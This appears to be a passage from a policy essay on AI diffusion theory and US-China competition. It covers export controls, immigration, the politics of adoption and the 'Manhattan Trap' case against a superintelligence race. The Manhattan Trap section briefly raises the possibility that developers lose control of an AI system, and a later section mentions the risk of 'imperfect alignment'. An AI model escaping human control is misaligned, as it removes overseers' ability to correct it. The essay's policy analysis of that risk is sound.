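American policy has also used "diffusion" to refer to exports of AI technology rather than its adoption by American firms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion rule. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, describes it as a set of tiers that determined which countries could obtain advanced American chips and the trained parameters of some models, how many chips they could have and on what conditions. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, calls diffusion in this sense "strategic international diffusion" and complains that it dominates the discussion.

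Ding objects to chip controls because he thinks they are part of a wider obsession with technology leaking abroad. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, he groups controls on high-end training chips with the refusal of visas to Chinese graduate students. He argues that no country monopolised the main inventions of earlier industrial revolutions, so the United States won't be able to cut China off from AI. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a summary of a 2025 conversation with him, he recommends "running fast" over restricting China.

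His history explains how ideas spread better than how chips do. Once its engineers understand a method, a country can use it widely, but it still has to make or buy millions of chips even if it knows how they work. Spreading AI requires those chips, so his own theory also supports export controls. China-US Focus, in an article prompted by DeepSeek's success, points out that a developer trains a model once but needs hardware for as long as people use it. On that reasoning, restricting the chips that run models would hurt China more in the long run than restricting those that train them.

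In the example of countries A and B, B started five years late but adopted the technology faster, and by year 20 it had gained 9 per cent against A's 4 per cent. If A had kept the technology from B for another five years, B would still have gained 6 per cent. But if a chip shortage had halved B's speed of adoption from the start, B would have gained only 4.5 per cent and lost nearly all its lead. So someone who agrees with Ding that the advantage comes from diffusion could reasonably want tighter export controls than someone who cares only about the frontier.

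The main drawback of the controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Chen says that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from less than 10 per cent before the first controls in 2022 to nearly 50 per cent three years later, and that DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. Chinese output has surely grown, but the market share doesn't show by how much, because the controls also cut foreign sales. If Chinese firms sold 10 chips out of 100, and the controls then kept out 80 of the 90 foreign ones, the Chinese share would rise to half with no increase in output.

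Controls can also drive other countries towards Chinese suppliers. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* describes a conflict between spreading American AI abroad and keeping it secure. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* is more hopeful, arguing that the controls give American firms time to win foreign customers, whose payments can then fund better models and more computing power. This argument differs somewhat from Ding's, because when an Indonesian factory adopts American AI, Indonesia gets the productivity gain and the United States earns a supplier's profit, as leading-sector theory would predict.

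Beijing has recently been restricting chips too. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington eased its rules in January 2026 and approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI, to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then held back the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Part of China's chip shortage therefore results from its own government's policy. Beijing is accepting slower adoption now in the hope of a secure supply later, and diffusion theory implies that this is a large sacrifice.

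### Engineers and foreign students

Most of Ding's positive proposals concern people. He wants more support for community colleges and more "applied technology centres", which test equipment and do practical research for firms. He also wants full use of the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He favours the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which employs specialists to help small manufacturers use new technology.

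In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, an essay from the Biden years, Jordan Schneider and Matthew Mittelsteadt agree about the goal but warn against investing too much in training for one technology, because nobody knows which skills AI will make valuable. They would rather teach people to keep learning new tools, as computer science students already have to. Ding's historical evidence favours specialised disciplines such as electrical engineering, but those disciplines developed around machines that changed more slowly than AI does, and a course on today's models might be out of date before its first students graduated.

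Ding's advice on immigration is more specific. In Drezner and colleagues, he calls it "self-destructive" to close the door to Chinese students, who widen the American base of AI engineers. The case for refusing some of them is that a student in a leading laboratory might take its methods home. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends largely on who stays. Graduates who remain in the United States add to its skills for decades instead of adding to China's, and most Chinese students who earn American doctorates in technical subjects have historically stayed for at least several years.

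But doctoral students are closer to elite researchers than to the ordinary engineers whom Ding values most. His theory better supports admitting the far larger number of people who take a master's degree in computing and then work for an insurer or a hospital. They also pose less risk of theft, because they seldom have access to anything worth stealing.

Ding doesn't think the Trump administration has followed this advice. In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he gives the AI Action Plan some credit for naming slow adoption as the bottleneck. But he compares the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient is bleeding to death, because he thinks the administration has hurt the country's ability to spread AI much more than it has helped.

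### The missing politics

The political scientist Daniel Drezner finds Ding's historical argument persuasive but "devoid of politics". In Drezner and colleagues, he objects that the book offers governments no choices or trade-offs and mostly omits the losers from adoption. The long delays make this omission more serious because, if a power transition begins decades before anyone notices it, a politician who acts in time will have left office long before the results appear.

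Ding replies that the gains from adoption are spread across many firms. Suppose a policy for spreading AI and a policy for the AI industry are each worth $10 billion. Five AI laboratories would get $2 billion each from the industry policy and would hire lobbyists to secure it. If 100,000 small firms shared the gains from spreading AI, each would get $100,000, and few would lobby for it. This explains well why governments neglect diffusion, but it also explains why they will probably ignore Ding's advice. He adds that scholars can at least tell leaders what not to do, and that putting the findings into practice is the policymakers' job.

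The losers deserve more attention than he gives them, because they may be easier to organise than the winners. A licensed profession that AI threatens already has an association and allies in the legislature. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the same set of reviews, call such obstacles "political firewalls" and cite American efforts to block renewable energy.

China's system may weaken this kind of resistance. Chen explains that the leading AI cities rely on migrant workers who lack local *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to public services. Local officials have no formal political responsibility for these workers, so they hear fewer complaints when machines replace migrants. That could speed up adoption for a while. Chen worries that the job losses will lead to unrest later, and he doesn't expect China's shrinking workforce to solve the problem, since AI is more likely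 to replace office staff than electricians.

### The Manhattan Trap

Another well-known argument against a megaproject starts from nearly the opposite assumption. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing towards it would be disastrous. A rival that feared permanent defeat might attack before the project was complete, and hurried developers might lose control of the system. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would be stronger than the courts, Congress and the army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made, more likely to end in war.

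Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table gives invented scores for one country.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Even imperfect inspections can therefore help, if they make each side fairly confident that the other will hold back. In AI Frontiers, Katzke and Futerman suggest monitoring energy use, auditing data centres and building checks into the chips themselves.

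The result depends on the score for racing alone, and Aschenbrenner and Katzke disagree mainly about this score. A government that thought it could build superintelligence safely and without provoking an attack might put it at 5. Racing would then be better whatever the other country did. In this prisoner's dilemma, inspections would not change the government's preference, but a treaty with penalties might.

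Ding doubts that a lead would be decisive, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that it would be. Together, their critiques imply that a megaproject is probably a poor use of public money if the lead wouldn't be decisive, and extremely dangerous if it would be. Advocates' best reply is that a lead would be very useful without being frightening enough to start a war, as the cryptography findings of December 2026 might suggest. The critiques also lead to different policies, as Ding has no objection to private laboratories working at the frontier, while Katzke and Futerman want governments to agree on limits.

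### A race to adopt

A contest over adoption should be calmer than one over superintelligence because it lasts for decades, has no decisive endpoint, and gives countries no reason to attack the places where a rival trains its workers, such as community colleges. Ding told the Senate committee to "keep calm" about China's AI and said that American regulation would not let China race ahead.

But power transitions depend on relative growth, so a government that accepts Ding's argument has reason to worry whenever its rival adopts AI faster. Ding himself calls the process a marathon, which is still a kind of race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into the economy and one to bring it into national security organisations. Rivalry over adoption is more likely to cause trade disputes than war.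 Chen expects that if Chinese makers of humanoid robots solve their technical problems, they could repeat what happened with solar panels and electric cars, when fierce competition at home led to overcapacity and a flood of exports.

Hurried adoption has risks of its own. Arbel and Tokson quote an order from Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, to bring AI into a range of military systems. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", or AI not doing what people intend. The order was about using AI, not inventing it, so a focus on diffusion doesn't remove the pressure to cut corners. Arbel and Tokson expect this pressure to lead people to hand too many decisions to AI, and point to drones in Ukraine that can pick and destroy targets without explicit human permission. In civilian life, if a model runs a thousand hospitals, a fault that would have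 harmed few patients in a trial at one hospital could harm many before anyone could replace the model.

Safety work can also help AI to spread. Schneider and Mittelsteadt want light regulation but also want the government to invest in safety, because a frightened public might demand rules that stop useful AI. A hospital will probably adopt a well-tested model more willingly and keep it longer. This suggests that careful adoption may not slow a country much over twenty years, even if it looks slow in the first two, though nobody has measured the trade-off.

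### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were both promoting adoption at home while trying to control what left the country. The United States had the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, and China had AI Plus. Neither country had a public programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Ding noted in his 2023 testimony that Chinese laboratories could legally rent American chips they weren't allowed to buy. Washington moved to stop this in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand,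 with an exception for American companies there. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres abroad will have to identify their end users, and that many in Congress want to go further.

These rules restrict both training and using AI models, because a Chinese firm may rent chips for either purpose. They came amid a scandal over American chips reaching China, which had divided Trump's cabinet, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). That same week, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume.

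China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows each user, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. It has since reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Ding warned in 2024 that policymakers in the US and China were preoccupied with monopolising innovations, and the export list suggests that Beijing worries about technology leaking abroad much as Washington does.

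Trump and Xi met three times during the year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after the September summit in Washington, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but there were no major breakthroughs. According to China's account of the talks, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the governments postponed the dispute over technology restrictions and extended their trade truce by only two months.

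Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American chip rule took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more positive result, though "minimum guardrails" could cover almost anything. An incident channel and some guardrails would be a modest start on the cooperation that Katzke and Futerman want, but they fall far short of a limit on superintelligence. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and the trade truce was due to expire in January.
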